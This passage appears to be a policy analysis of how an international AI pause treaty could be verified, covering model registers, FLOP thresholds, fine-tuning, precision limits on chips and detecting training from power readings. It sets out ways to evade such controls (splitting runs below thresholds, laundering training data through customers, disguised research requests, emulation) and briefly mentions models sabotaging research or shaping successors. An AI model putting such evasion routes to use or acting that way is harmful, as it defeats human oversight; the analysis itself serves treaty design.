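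Barnett and colleagues also give uncontrolled automated research as a reason to restrict inference, and add that limits on training matter less if dangerous models already exist. The evidence from 2026 makes it unsafe to assume that existing models can't substantially automate AI research, though it does not prove that they can. A treaty written now would therefore need rules for inference from the beginning. Such rules are harder to enforce than limits on training. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to check whether someone is creating a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, and they warn that checking existing models might become impossible as models improve.

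### A register of approved models

Inspectors could keep a register of approved models and allow monitored chips to run only those. For each model they would record a hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights, which changes if anyone alters even one weight. They could then compare it with the hash of the model in use. They could also rerun a sample of requests to check that the outputs match, since *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that modern inference software gives exactly reproducible results when the verifier knows the relevant conditions.

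Checking a model's weights against a register of approved models would expose ordinary reinforcement learning. The first round of rollouts could come from an approved model, but after one update the weights would no longer match the register. Inspectors would also catch an operator serving a secretly trained model. The register would have to include compressed copies of each model, because their weights differ from the original's. It would also have to include adapters, which are small files that change a model's behaviour without changing its main weights, and it would need a way to admit new models from small, legal training runs.

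A register cannot restrict what people do with an approved model. The developer could still use the model to stockpile training data or run research agents around the clock. A register also does not help with copies running elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. That could work for models whose developers have kept the weights secret, but anyone can already download the weights of many others.

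### A share reserved for customers

Requiring a developer to reserve a share of its computing for outside customers limits its own use of its models without anyone having to judge the purpose of each request. The developer's research agents and in-house rollouts would have to fit into the rest. Auditors would need to check customer accounts, payments and how much computing each customer used.

The weak point is the definition of a customer. A friendly company could buy access, generate scored rollouts and give them to the developer. The AI Futures Project's rule against buying AI-generated data is meant to prevent this, but auditors could enforce it only by tracing the developer's training data to its source, perhaps years after it was produced. A customer that does its own AI research would also count towards the required share, even though its work might advance AI as much as the developer's.

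A fixed percentage also allows more computing for research as a company buys chips. If a company's capacity grew at the rate Epoch AI reports for the world's total, 5 per cent of it after a year would equal 13 per cent of what the company had at the start. A long pause would need a limit on the amount of computing used for research, or a percentage that falls as the company expands.

### Limits on using models for AI research

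Regulators could ban AI research with existing models outright or allow it only with weaker ones. The AI Futures Project's nine-month waiting period would delay when a capable model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. But the rule works only while companies keep training new models, because nine months into a full pause, every model would be old enough to use for research. A pause would need a fixed cut-off date or a ceiling on capability, which the project mentions as a more complicated alternative.

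Auditors would have to decide which requests count as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible with some trial and error. An agent that designs training methods all day would be easy to classify, but a request to speed up matrix code would be much harder, because the result could be used in a weather model or a new language model. Researchers could also split a project into small questions and send them from ordinary customer accounts, or use a competitor's model. AI companies already watch for people trying to make biological weapons, but those requests stand out far more than requests for help with code.

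Developers could also train models to refuse to help with AI research. Barnett and colleagues rate a written ban on AI research in a model's rules of behaviour as technically ready. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about the broader idea of models that refuse to help violate international agreements. They expect it to take a few years of research for current models, and think it may be extremely difficult for future ones. Getting a model to follow a ban when someone disguises the request is much harder than writing the ban. Training an existing model to refuse also changes its weights, so this training would have to fit within the pause's limits or receive an exemption.

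### Logs that could become training data

Logs would help enforce all these rules. An operator could record each request, the answer, the account, the model's hash and the chip time used. Auditors could then search for accounts that collect many answers to the same problem, or for a supposed customer whose output goes back to the developer. Logs would not stop a violation as it happened, but they would make cheating over months risky, especially if employees knew that auditors might interview them. They would miss anything the operator ran outside the logging system, so auditors would also need to check that the logs account for all the computing.

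Customers would object to inspectors reading their requests. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI auditors, because operators can wipe an AI's memory after each check. An AI auditor could report that an account looked suspicious without passing on what the customer wrote.

A complete log is also a store of training data. Experiments by Sheng and colleagues suggest that even a short excerpt could be valuable, so limiting how much text a developer keeps would give little protection. Inspectors could hold the full logs and let the developer keep only hashes of the answers. If inspectors later found a suspicious training file, they could compare it with the logs, but they would need the full text to do this reliably because changing one word in an answer changes its hash.

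## Small training runs and fine-tuning

A developer who has collected good answers as training data still has to train a model on them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows small training runs, restricting only those above certain thresholds of total FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

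### The limits in chips and days

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft treaty | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for post-training an existing model | Illegal | More than 73 days |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Illegal | More than 2 years |

Sixteen H100s is the most that anyone may keep outside a monitored facility. The times assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of each chip's peak speed, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second:

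16 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

At that speed, 10^22 FLOP takes about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and 10^24 takes about two years. Scher and colleagues want the 10^22 limit to be high enough that hobbyists don't cross it by accident. The 10^24 limit is high enough that reaching it on unmonitored chips would be impractical.

This arithmetic offers much less protection against further training of existing models. Someone with 16 H100s could download a strong model and use 10^23 FLOP to improve it in 73 days. The run would be illegal without approval, but the site would have no inspector.

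Developers can't reduce their compute total by using lower-precision arithmetic, because the draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is larger. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit does roughly halve the running time, so a 10^22 FLOP run that takes two weeks in 16-bit would take about one week in 8-bit.

Training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token, so 10^22 FLOP would train a model with 1 billion weights on about 1.7 trillion tokens. The upper limit would allow a model with 10 billion weights and about 17 trillion tokens. GPT-3, the 175-billion-weight model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so a developer could do a training run of that size with approval.

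Newer models are well above the limit. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Anyone can download the weights of all three. GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25, according to MIRI's summary of the draft, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers it likely that the largest runs have passed 10^26. GPT-6 Astra may have taken about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, if OpenAI trained it for five months on 100,000 chips, each as fast as three H100s, at half their peak 8-bit speed.

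There are few good estimates for the open-weight models of 2026. The safety report gives a growth rate of about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models. A developer who kept that pace after gpt-oss-120B would have reached 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP by August 2026, which is 25 times the limit.

### Getting a medium-sized run approved

Suppose a hospital group wants to train a language model with 7 billion weights on 1.2 trillion tokens of medical and general text. This takes about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or nine days on 64 H100s, so the run needs approval and has to take place in a monitored facility.

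Before the run starts, the hospital's government reports it to the coalition's technical body. Reviewers examine the code and data at the facility or through a secure system that the technical body has approved. The data might include patients' records, so the technical body logs access to them, and inspectors may not remove data or storage devices.

American and Chinese inspectors at the facility then check the code against the approved-techniques list. Scher and colleagues don't say which methods the list would contain, but their definition of frontier training methods covers everything from a model's architecture to how developers select or generate data. It leaves out prompting, which doesn't change a model's weights.

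Training can start once both inspectors have agreed. Engineers often have to adjust a run while it is going, so the technical body approves some small changes in advance, and the hospital reports any it makes. The technical body can test the finished model and checkpoints saved during training for dangerous abilities. The tests also show how much ability a given number of FLOP now produces.

This lets inspectors see far more of a run than power or network readings could. But the draft sets no deadline for their decision, so a nine-day run might wait for months. Either government could also withhold consent to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute.

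### Work that fits under the limits

Most narrow models need far less than 10^22 FLOP. For example, training an image model with 300 million weights to read X-rays takes about 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP if it goes through a million images 100 times, with each image cut into 200 patches. Sixteen H100s could finish in 38 minutes at the speed assumed above. Models that inspect factory parts or sort documents can be similarly small.

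Much safety research would also fit within the limits. For example, researchers might train a model to misbehave in a known way and then test whether their methods detect the misbehavior. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens for such an experiment takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The limits would mainly obstruct research on problems that appear only when developers train very large models, unless the technical body granted an exemption.

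### Small experiments that prepare for a large run

AI developers usually try a new training method on small models before using it in an expensive run. A pause that allows small runs could therefore let them develop better methods to use when the pause ends.

Many past improvements needed little computing. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, added up the FLOP in each innovation's original experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware. Either capping the total FLOP at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or limiting the hardware to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. A quarter needed almost no FLOP, because they performed the same calculations more efficiently and researchers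 could check them without training whole models.

The transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced it took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 1/250 of what the draft treaty allows in a single run without permission. Barnett's cap applies to the combined compute of all of an innovation's experiments, while the draft limits each run separately and doesn't limit the number of runs.

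These estimates leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing on larger models, so they understate how much compute researchers used. Among innovations that need a meaningful amount of training, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks limits at that level may slow progress. However, researchers with less compute would look for experiments that need less of it.

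Small experiments can also miss improvements that matter at scale. An earlier estimate put the gain from a decade of better algorithms at 22,000-fold, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that the gain could be only 20-fold for a training run of 10^16 FLOP. At the scale of 2023 models, most of the measured gain came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, and most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. Researchers limited to tiny experiments might have underrated both changes. But a run of 10^22 FLOP is a million times larger than one of 10^16, so the draft treaty would leave researchers with a much better guide to what works at scale.

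### Cheap improvements to a strong model

Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). One per cent of DeepSeek-V3's total is 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which a developer could use with approval. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, 1 per cent would be 10^24 FLOP, ten times the post-training ceiling. The ceiling restricts the largest models most, though developers could still do a lot below it.

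Even without approval, a developer could train a 70-billion-weight model on 24 billion tokens, enough for 6 million worked solutions of 4,000 tokens each. Sheng and colleagues needed only thousands of saved answers to recover most of the gains from reinforcement learning, although their models were much smaller. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also warns about distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. The new model may gain comparable abilities while its training stays under the limit, because the much larger run that produced the original doesn't count toward it.

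The ceiling might prevent post-training like that used for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from V3, mainly with reinforcement learning. Scher and colleagues' training compute totals for the two models differ by about 10^24 FLOP, which is about ten times the ceiling. Both totals are rounded, so the true difference could be much smaller.

A developer might get around the ceiling by splitting training into smaller runs. The draft's articles on definitions and training contain no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Ten runs just below 10^22 FLOP would each avoid approval and together come close to 10^23, and further runs would take the total past that. Negotiators could close this gap with a rule that counts all the training done on a model and on every model derived from it. Inspectors would then need a record of where each set of weights came from.

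### How better algorithms stretch a fixed budget

If algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed for a given level of ability by the same factor every year, a fixed limit buys more and more:

effective budget = FLOP limit × (yearly factor)^years

If training becomes 3 times as efficient each year, a budget of 10^24 FLOP will achieve after three years what would take 27 times as much compute today. If the yearly gain is a factor of 6, the multiple is 216. Eventually, a run small enough to need no approval would match what a run at the upper limit can achieve now.

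| Yearly factor | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after three years | Years until 10^22 FLOP matches today's 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 × 10^24 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 10^27 | 2.0 |
| 60 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 1.1 |

The usual figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, which covered 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the study found the pre-training computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.8 to 6.3. A separate estimate, based on falling prices for running open-weight models and adjusted for cheaper hardware, gives 3.2.

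Newer estimates tend to be higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on one scale of ability. They found faster progress than earlier work but call the results broadly consistent with it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a factor of 16 to 60. It fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that used training compute most efficiently, and includes gains from post-training, which the 2024 study mostly left out. In the LessWrong discussion, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a commenter called this an overestimate. One reason to agree is that developers may have tuned later models to do well on benchmarks.

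Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates progress at several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. It seems reasonable to plan for a factor of 3 to 10 a year, with some allowance for faster progress. But all these estimates come from years when companies could spend freely on research, so progress would probably be slower during a pause.

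Better data may also explain much of the progress, as Epoch AI suggests. This would be a problem for a pause that lets people run existing models, because those models can generate and sort training data. A developer might then train a better model with the same 10^22 FLOP without inventing a new algorithm.

The technical body could lower the limits as algorithms improve. Its director-general may lower them immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both accept it. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, every limit would have to fall by two-thirds each year to compensate. After three years, the upper limit would be 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, and the largest unmonitored cluster would be equivalent to 0.6 of an H100.

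MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. The cluster limit would fall to the capacity of a home computer in roughly three and a half to four and a half years if progress is threefold a year, or in two to three years if it is sixfold. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governing AI through computing would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

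### Slowing the research itself

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research because they don't think governments can keep lowering the limits indefinitely. Under the draft, the technical body would classify restricted research as controlled, meaning monitored by officials, or prohibited. Countries would have to stop prohibited work and could not fund, publish, teach or host it. This would cut researchers off from their employers, large clusters and one another's results, all of which have helped AI advance quickly.

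Governments may need to monitor only a small number of people closely. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom several hundred are probably critical to frontier development. Governments could interview these researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from restricted research. Testing the models from approved runs would show whether the same number of FLOP produced more capable models than before.

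A small secret project would be much harder to catch. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some research might involve only a few people with ordinary hardware. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need 42 minutes to perform as many FLOP as all the original transformer experiments. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing requirement 7.2-fold, or almost two years of average progress. If someone made a discovery like that in secret, testing declared models would not reveal it. The restrictions would probably slow progress considerably, but the limits still need a margin for any progress that occurs despite them.

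### Whether the limits should be higher or lower

Other proposals would allow much larger runs. In the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, one proposal would ban training above 10^25 FLOP and two would ban it only above 10^27. Those two would require licensing or monitoring from 10^25, so the hospital in the example could train its model without permission.

One argument for higher limits is that people have been able to download DeepSeek-V3 for about two years without a catastrophe, so banning new models of that size would give up useful work for little obvious gain in safety. Low limits also burden universities, since a laboratory with 16 H100s could in a week use all the computing allowed for a single run without approval. FLOP are also a crude measure of danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between computing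 and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

But DeepSeek-V3 shows only what 3 × 10^24 FLOP could achieve in 2024. If training efficiency triples each year, the same amount of compute would match a run nine times larger after two years. A ban at 10^27 FLOP might stop a run like GPT-6 Astra's and little else. Hooker's criticism also implies that training compute can miss danger as well as exaggerate it. Governments can raise a limit that proves too strict, but they may be unable to recover a dangerous model once people have copied it.

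Lower limits would leave more time before better algorithms made permitted runs dangerous. They would also slow secret fine-tuning. Eight H100s would take 146 days to reach the post-training ceiling, while 16 would take 73. The earlier draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website says that 16 H100s is twice the limit the book calls clearly safe, but that the higher limit should remain safe for some time.

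Cutting the FLOP limits tenfold would gain only about two years at threefold yearly progress, 15 months at sixfold and seven months at sixtyfold. Inspectors would have to approve many more harmless projects, and if the cluster limit fell too, they would have to detect even smaller groups of chips. Barnett's results suggest that many useful experiments would go ahead anyway. Adding up all the training done on each existing model would be a better first step, because it would target improvements to strong models that take little compute, without requiring approval for a small model that reads X-rays.

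## Scientific simulation and other non-AI computing

A pause could free AI chips for scientists who simulate the climate, airflow over a wing or the movement of a molecule. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets no FLOP limit on such work, because it doesn't change a model's weights. However, many of these simulations need a kind of arithmetic that the newest AI chips do slowly.

### Why many simulations use 64-bit numbers

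Numerical precision is how finely a computer can distinguish one number from the next. A 64-bit number has about 16 significant decimal digits, while a 16-bit number has about three.

Suppose a climate model stores the air temperature at one point as 288 kelvin, or about 15°C, and the air warms by 0.01 kelvin at each step. After 100 steps the temperature should be 289. In the usual 16-bit format, the next number above 288 is 288.25, so the computer rounds 288.01 back to 288 at every step and the stored temperature never rises. In a common 8-bit format, the next number is 320. With 64 bits, the next number is less than a trillionth of a kelvin above 288.

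Neural networks tolerate coarse rounding much better than many scientific simulations do, though developers often keep more precise copies of the weights during training. The Next Platform's *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision* lists weather, climate, materials and turbulence simulations among the jobs that need 64 bits. Nuclear simulations traditionally use 64 bits too. But the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its forecasts in 32-bit arithmetic since 2021, and many molecular simulations do most of their arithmetic in 32 bits. Graphics rendering and DNA sequence comparison rarely need 64-bit arithmetic.

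### How AI chips lost 64-bit speed

The table gives peak speeds in trillions of FLOP per second, from Nvidia's published specifications as collected in *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026). The last column divides each chip's 64-bit speed by its size in H100-equivalents, using the draft treaty's 16-bit conversion.

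| Chip | 64-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | 64-bit speed per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 | 67 |
| B200 | 37 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 16 |
| B300 | 1.2 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 0.5 |
| Rubin | 33 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 8 |

The B300 matches the B200 in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic but has about a thirtieth of its 64-bit speed. A million H100s could perform 67 exaflops of 64-bit arithmetic (an exaflop is 10^18 FLOP per second). B300s totaling a million H100-equivalents would provide about half an exaflop.

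The loss matters less when a chip spends most of its time waiting for memory. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives the example of a program that updates each point on a grid from its neighbours, performing about half a FLOP for every byte it moves. An H100 moves 3.35 terabytes a second, so it can't exceed about 1.7 trillion FLOP per second here. The B300's memory could support 4 trillion, but its 64-bit units can perform only about 1.2 trillion. It would therefore run the program at roughly three-quarters of the H100's speed, even though its 64-bit peak is less than a fiftieth of the H100's.

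Probably less than half of the world's AI computing capacity would suit traditional simulation without major changes to the software. H100s, H200s and B200s are good candidates, but Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips lack fast 64-bit units. At recent growth rates, more than 60 per cent of the stock is less than a year old, and much of that is newer designs. Nvidia removed 64-bit speed from one of these, the B300, but restored much of it in its Rubin chips, which would help as they arrive.

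Software is another obstacle. *Ascend to Science* (2026) tested five scientific applications on Huawei's Ascend AI chips and found that performance depended on changing the precision, reorganising the calculations and managing the movement of data. A facility would therefore need to adapt scientific software before its idle AI chips could run it well.

### Building 64-bit results from 8-bit arithmetic

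Programmers can recover some of the lost speed through emulation, which splits one precise calculation into many coarse ones. The method used by Uchino and colleagues relies on remainders. To multiply 12 by 13, for example, a computer could work with the remainders after division by 9, 10 and 11:

- For 9, the remainders are 3 and 4. Their product is 12, which leaves 3.
- For 10, they are 2 and 3. Their product is 6.
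- For 11, they are 1 and 2. Their product is 2.

156 is the only number from 0 to 989 that leaves remainders of 3, 6 and 2 when divided by 9, 10 and 11, so the computer gets the exact answer without multiplying large numbers. For 64-bit matrices, the method scales the entries to whole numbers, uses 12 divisors and performs three 8-bit matrix multiplications for each divisor, or 36 in total.

On a B200, emulation with 8-bit floating-point numbers ran at 0.1 to 0.7 times the chip's normal 64-bit speed for the smaller matrices tested, and at 0.7 to 1.9 times for the larger ones. A version using 8-bit integers reached 3.9 times the normal speed, but Nvidia has also cut integer speed on the B300 and Rubin. The floating-point version needed 55 gigabytes of extra working memory, about a fifth of what a B300 has, to multiply two square matrices with 16,384 rows.

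The potential gain on a B300 is much larger because its normal 64-bit speed is low. Matsuoka calculates from a model that emulation could raise it to at most about 135 trillion FLOP per second for matrix multiplication. He expects three-dimensional Fourier transforms, which many turbulence and molecular codes use, to run at only 1.3 to 1.9 times the B300's normal speed. Some calculations with sparse matrices, which consist mostly of zeros, would for now run better on the ordinary 64-bit units.

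AMD and Nvidia disagree about how many real programs would benefit from emulation. Nicholas Malaya of AMD, Nvidia's main rival in scientific chips, estimates that it does little for 60 to 70 per cent of supercomputing work, because most codes don't rely on large matrix multiplications. Dan Ernst of Nvidia replies that memory often limits performance anyway, according to TechBriefly (2026). AMD has an interest in the answer, as it is developing a chip with fast 64-bit units. The two claims are compatible, since a code limited by memory gains little from faster arithmetic, whether emulated or run on 64-bit units.

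### Using precision to separate simulation from AI

The draft treaty would let the coalition's technical body restrict the precision of chips "in order to differentiate AI from non-AI workloads", but it doesn't explain how. One version of this restriction would let an operator declare a hall for simulation only and disable the chips' low-precision units. Inspectors would then need to check that nobody had turned the units back on, which would require trustworthy firmware from the manufacturer.

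This would slow covert training but not prevent it, because a 64-bit unit can also multiply 8-bit numbers. The table shows how long 10,000 chips running at half their peak speed would take to perform 10^24 FLOP, the draft's upper limit for a training run.

| Chip | Using 8-bit arithmetic | Using only native 64-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 28 hours | 35 days |
| B200 | 12 hours | 63 days |
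| B300 | 12 hours | 5 years |

The B300 figure is reassuring only if inspectors also disable 32-bit arithmetic, because the chip performs 75 trillion 32-bit FLOP per second, enough to finish the same run in about a month. Allowing only 64-bit arithmetic would also stop 32-bit weather forecasts, many molecular simulations and most rendering. Traditional climate and fluid codes would still run on H100s, B200s and B300s, but on B300s those that do a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data would be very slow.

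Emulating 64-bit arithmetic weakens the idea further because it uses the same low-precision units as AI, so operators of B300s would have good reason to ask for those units back. The software is already widely available, since Nvidia includes 64-bit emulation in its standard mathematics library. Mukunoki (2025), in *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*, went further and multiplied 64-bit matrices without using any of the chip's 64-bit floating-point instructions. Inspectors could therefore no longer infer from busy 8-bit units that a hall was running AI.

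The technical body could allow low-precision arithmetic only through a locked emulation library. But someone cheating could pass the matrices from a training run through that library. At Matsuoka's upper bound, 10,000 B300s would then reach 10^24 FLOP in 17 days. That is 33 times slower than with direct 8-bit arithmetic. A run of GPT-6 Astra's estimated size would take 100,000 B300s about 19 years. Precision limits could therefore help block frontier-scale training, but they are too weak to enforce the draft's ceiling in a large hall.

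### Neural networks trained for science

Many scientists now train neural networks to replace all or part of a simulation. A weather model can learn from decades of observations and then produce a forecast in minutes. A materials model can learn the forces between atoms from detailed quantum calculations, and a molecular simulation can then use that model at every step. One project may therefore combine 64-bit simulation, training and inference.

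The largest of these networks exceed the draft treaty's limits:

- ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP by the company's count. That is slightly above the ceiling.
- Evo 2, a 2025 model of DNA led by the Arc Institute, has 40 billion weights and trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The usual rule of six FLOP per weight for each token gives 2.2 × 10^24, more than twice the ceiling.
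- GraphCast, Google DeepMind's 2023 weather model, trained for about four weeks on 32 TPU v4 chips. At half their peak speed, this comes to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, just above the level that requires approval.

Training a new biological model like ESM3 or Evo 2 would require one of the draft's exemptions, even though the draft encourages AI research for particular applications. There is a reasonable case for granting one, since a model of protein sequences can't plan or write software. But the training methods may carry over to general models, and a narrow model can also be misused. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data to make misuse harder.

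From outside the chip, training a protein model can look much like training a language model, because both may use a transformer. An inspector would need to see the data to tell amino acids from text. The draft provides that access for runs above 10^22 FLOP, so the largest science models would be easier to tell apart from language models than small ones.

Hybrid programs are also hard to classify under the draft's definitions, and Scher and colleagues admit that its definition of AI may be too broad. Many weather centres already run a forecast forward and then work backward through its equations to correct the starting conditions. The mathematics resembles the backward pass in training, but it produces a better estimate of today's weather. If the forecast contains a neural network and the same software can adjust its weights, inspectors would have to check which numbers the program changes.

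### Inspecting national laboratories

The draft treaty's definition of a covered cluster includes "every supercomputer", so it covers machines that governments use for nuclear weapons research, such as El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. El Capitan has about 44,500 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. They could reach the draft's training ceiling in about six and a half hours if they ran 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed.

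Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could distinguish AI from other work by reading the code, rerunning jobs or taking general measurements of chip activity. Reading code or rerunning jobs could expose weapons designs if Chinese inspectors did this at Livermore, and China would face the same problem with American inspectors. General measurements reveal less, and researchers have begun to test them on simulations. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) included 65 scientific-computing runs in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) covered 25 non-AI workloads.

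Scher and colleagues justify the draft's lighter checks for sensitive sites partly by arguing that a military data centre may have nothing to do with AI. But supercomputers are increasingly built for AI as well as simulation. Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, is getting a system based on Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, which Nvidia (2026) markets for both. IT-Online reports that Doudna, the US Energy Department's next flagship machine at Berkeley, will handle simulation, AI training and inference together.

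Under the draft, countries should avoid keeping AI chips in the same facility as unrelated computers, because mixing them could make chip use harder to verify. Scher and colleagues compare this to the START I arms treaty, which kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites. But they don't consider separation strictly necessary. Data centres often mix the two kinds of hardware today, and moving equipment might cost more than the extra monitoring. Separation would also do little to make chip use easier to verify in a supercomputer that runs its simulations on AI chips.

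Weapons laboratories could instead use chips with fast 64-bit units and their low-precision units permanently disabled. Inspectors could then check the hardware without seeing the simulation codes. Mujtaba reports in *AMD MI430X Will Be The "Highest Performance" FP64 GPU Ever Built* that AMD's planned MI430X has up to six times Rubin's 64-bit speed, though AMD (2026) describes its figures as engineering projections. However, the laboratories could not do their own AI work on chips restricted this way, and the faster 64-bit units would speed up training at that precision.

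### How many idle chips simulation could use

The 500 supercomputers in the public TOP500 ranking of June 2025 reached a combined 14 exaflops in a standard 64-bit test. If an H100 achieved 70 per cent of its peak in that test, about 300,000 of them would match the whole list, or 2 per cent of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. The ranking omits some secret machines and some that owners never submit, but even if the true total were several times larger, it would be small compared with the stock of AI chips.

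Scientists would probably use more computing if it became cheap. Germany's Leibniz Supercomputing Centre, for example, is replacing its system with one about 30 times as powerful. A 30-fold increase at every centre on the list would require the equivalent of 9 million H100s, or 56 per cent of the end-2025 stock. Electricity might not be the main barrier, because an H100 running at its full 700 watts uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs roughly $500 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, excluding cooling and staff.

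Much of the stock of AI chips lacks fast 64-bit arithmetic, and scientists would need time to adapt their codes. Research budgets would also have to pay for the buildings and engineers. If a pause left a quarter of the end-2025 stock idle, doubling the computing power of the public list would use about 7.5 per cent of the idle capacity. Adding ten times the list's computing power would use about 75 per cent, but probably only after years of investment in software. In the first year or two, simulation could make a large difference to science while leaving most of the idle chips unused.

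## Recognising training from power, memory and utilisation readings

An inspector who can't read a weapons laboratory's code or a customer's prompts can still measure the chips while they work. Training draws power, fills memory and moves data in patterns that usually differ from those of inference or simulation. Rahman and Tajdari built software that recognises these patterns, and it was right about 98 per cent of the time. However, they ran the chips themselves, so they didn't test the software on falsified readings. Even a small error rate would also produce many false alarms when inspectors watch a large data centre all day.

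### What training does to a chip

Each training step starts with the same forward pass as inference, followed by a backward pass that takes about twice as much arithmetic. The chip then updates the weights, which takes little arithmetic but a lot of reading and writing memory, so its power draw dips briefly. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* reports that this dip helps more than any other feature in recognising training.

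Training also takes more memory than running a model. Besides the weights, the chips must hold a gradient for each weight, which indicates how to change it to reduce the error. They also hold the optimiser state, mostly running averages of past gradients that help set the size of each update. In a common set-up, all this comes to 16 bytes per weight, so a model with 7 billion weights needs 112 gigabytes for training but only 14 to run in 16-bit numbers. Full memory doesn't prove a chip is training, though, because serving software can fill the spare space with the KV caches of customers' requests. A low reading doesn't rule out training either, because ordinary software can move much of the training data held in memory to the host computer, as Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) did when fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*.

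When many chips train one model together, their power use also rises and falls in step. They all compute, pause to exchange gradients, and compute again, often about once a second. An H100's power drops by 80 per cent almost instantly during such a pause, according to *EasyRider* (2026), and the power use of a 50,000-chip job might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart cite swings of tens of megawatts during the training of Meta's Llama 3.1. Power use doesn't usually rise and fall in step across chips that serve customers, because requests arrive and finish at different moments.

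### Why power alone doesn't identify training

Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy will always make training hard to hide, because the backward pass makes training take three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. This assumes that the chip is equally efficient at both, which often isn't true. In the earlier example, a 70-billion-weight model on one H100 took about 21 milliseconds per token, which uses 6.3 joules at 300 watts when serving a single customer. Training the same model takes about 0.3 joules per token if the chips draw 700 watts and reach half their peak 8-bit speed.

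Even where the ratio holds, it applies to each token and doesn't determine how much power a chip draws:

power = energy per token × tokens per second

A chip that sustains 400 trillion FLOP per second on a model with 7 billion weights can read prompts at about 28,600 tokens per second or train on about 9,500. Training takes three times as much arithmetic per token, but the chip processes a third as many tokens per second, so it draws roughly the same power in both cases.

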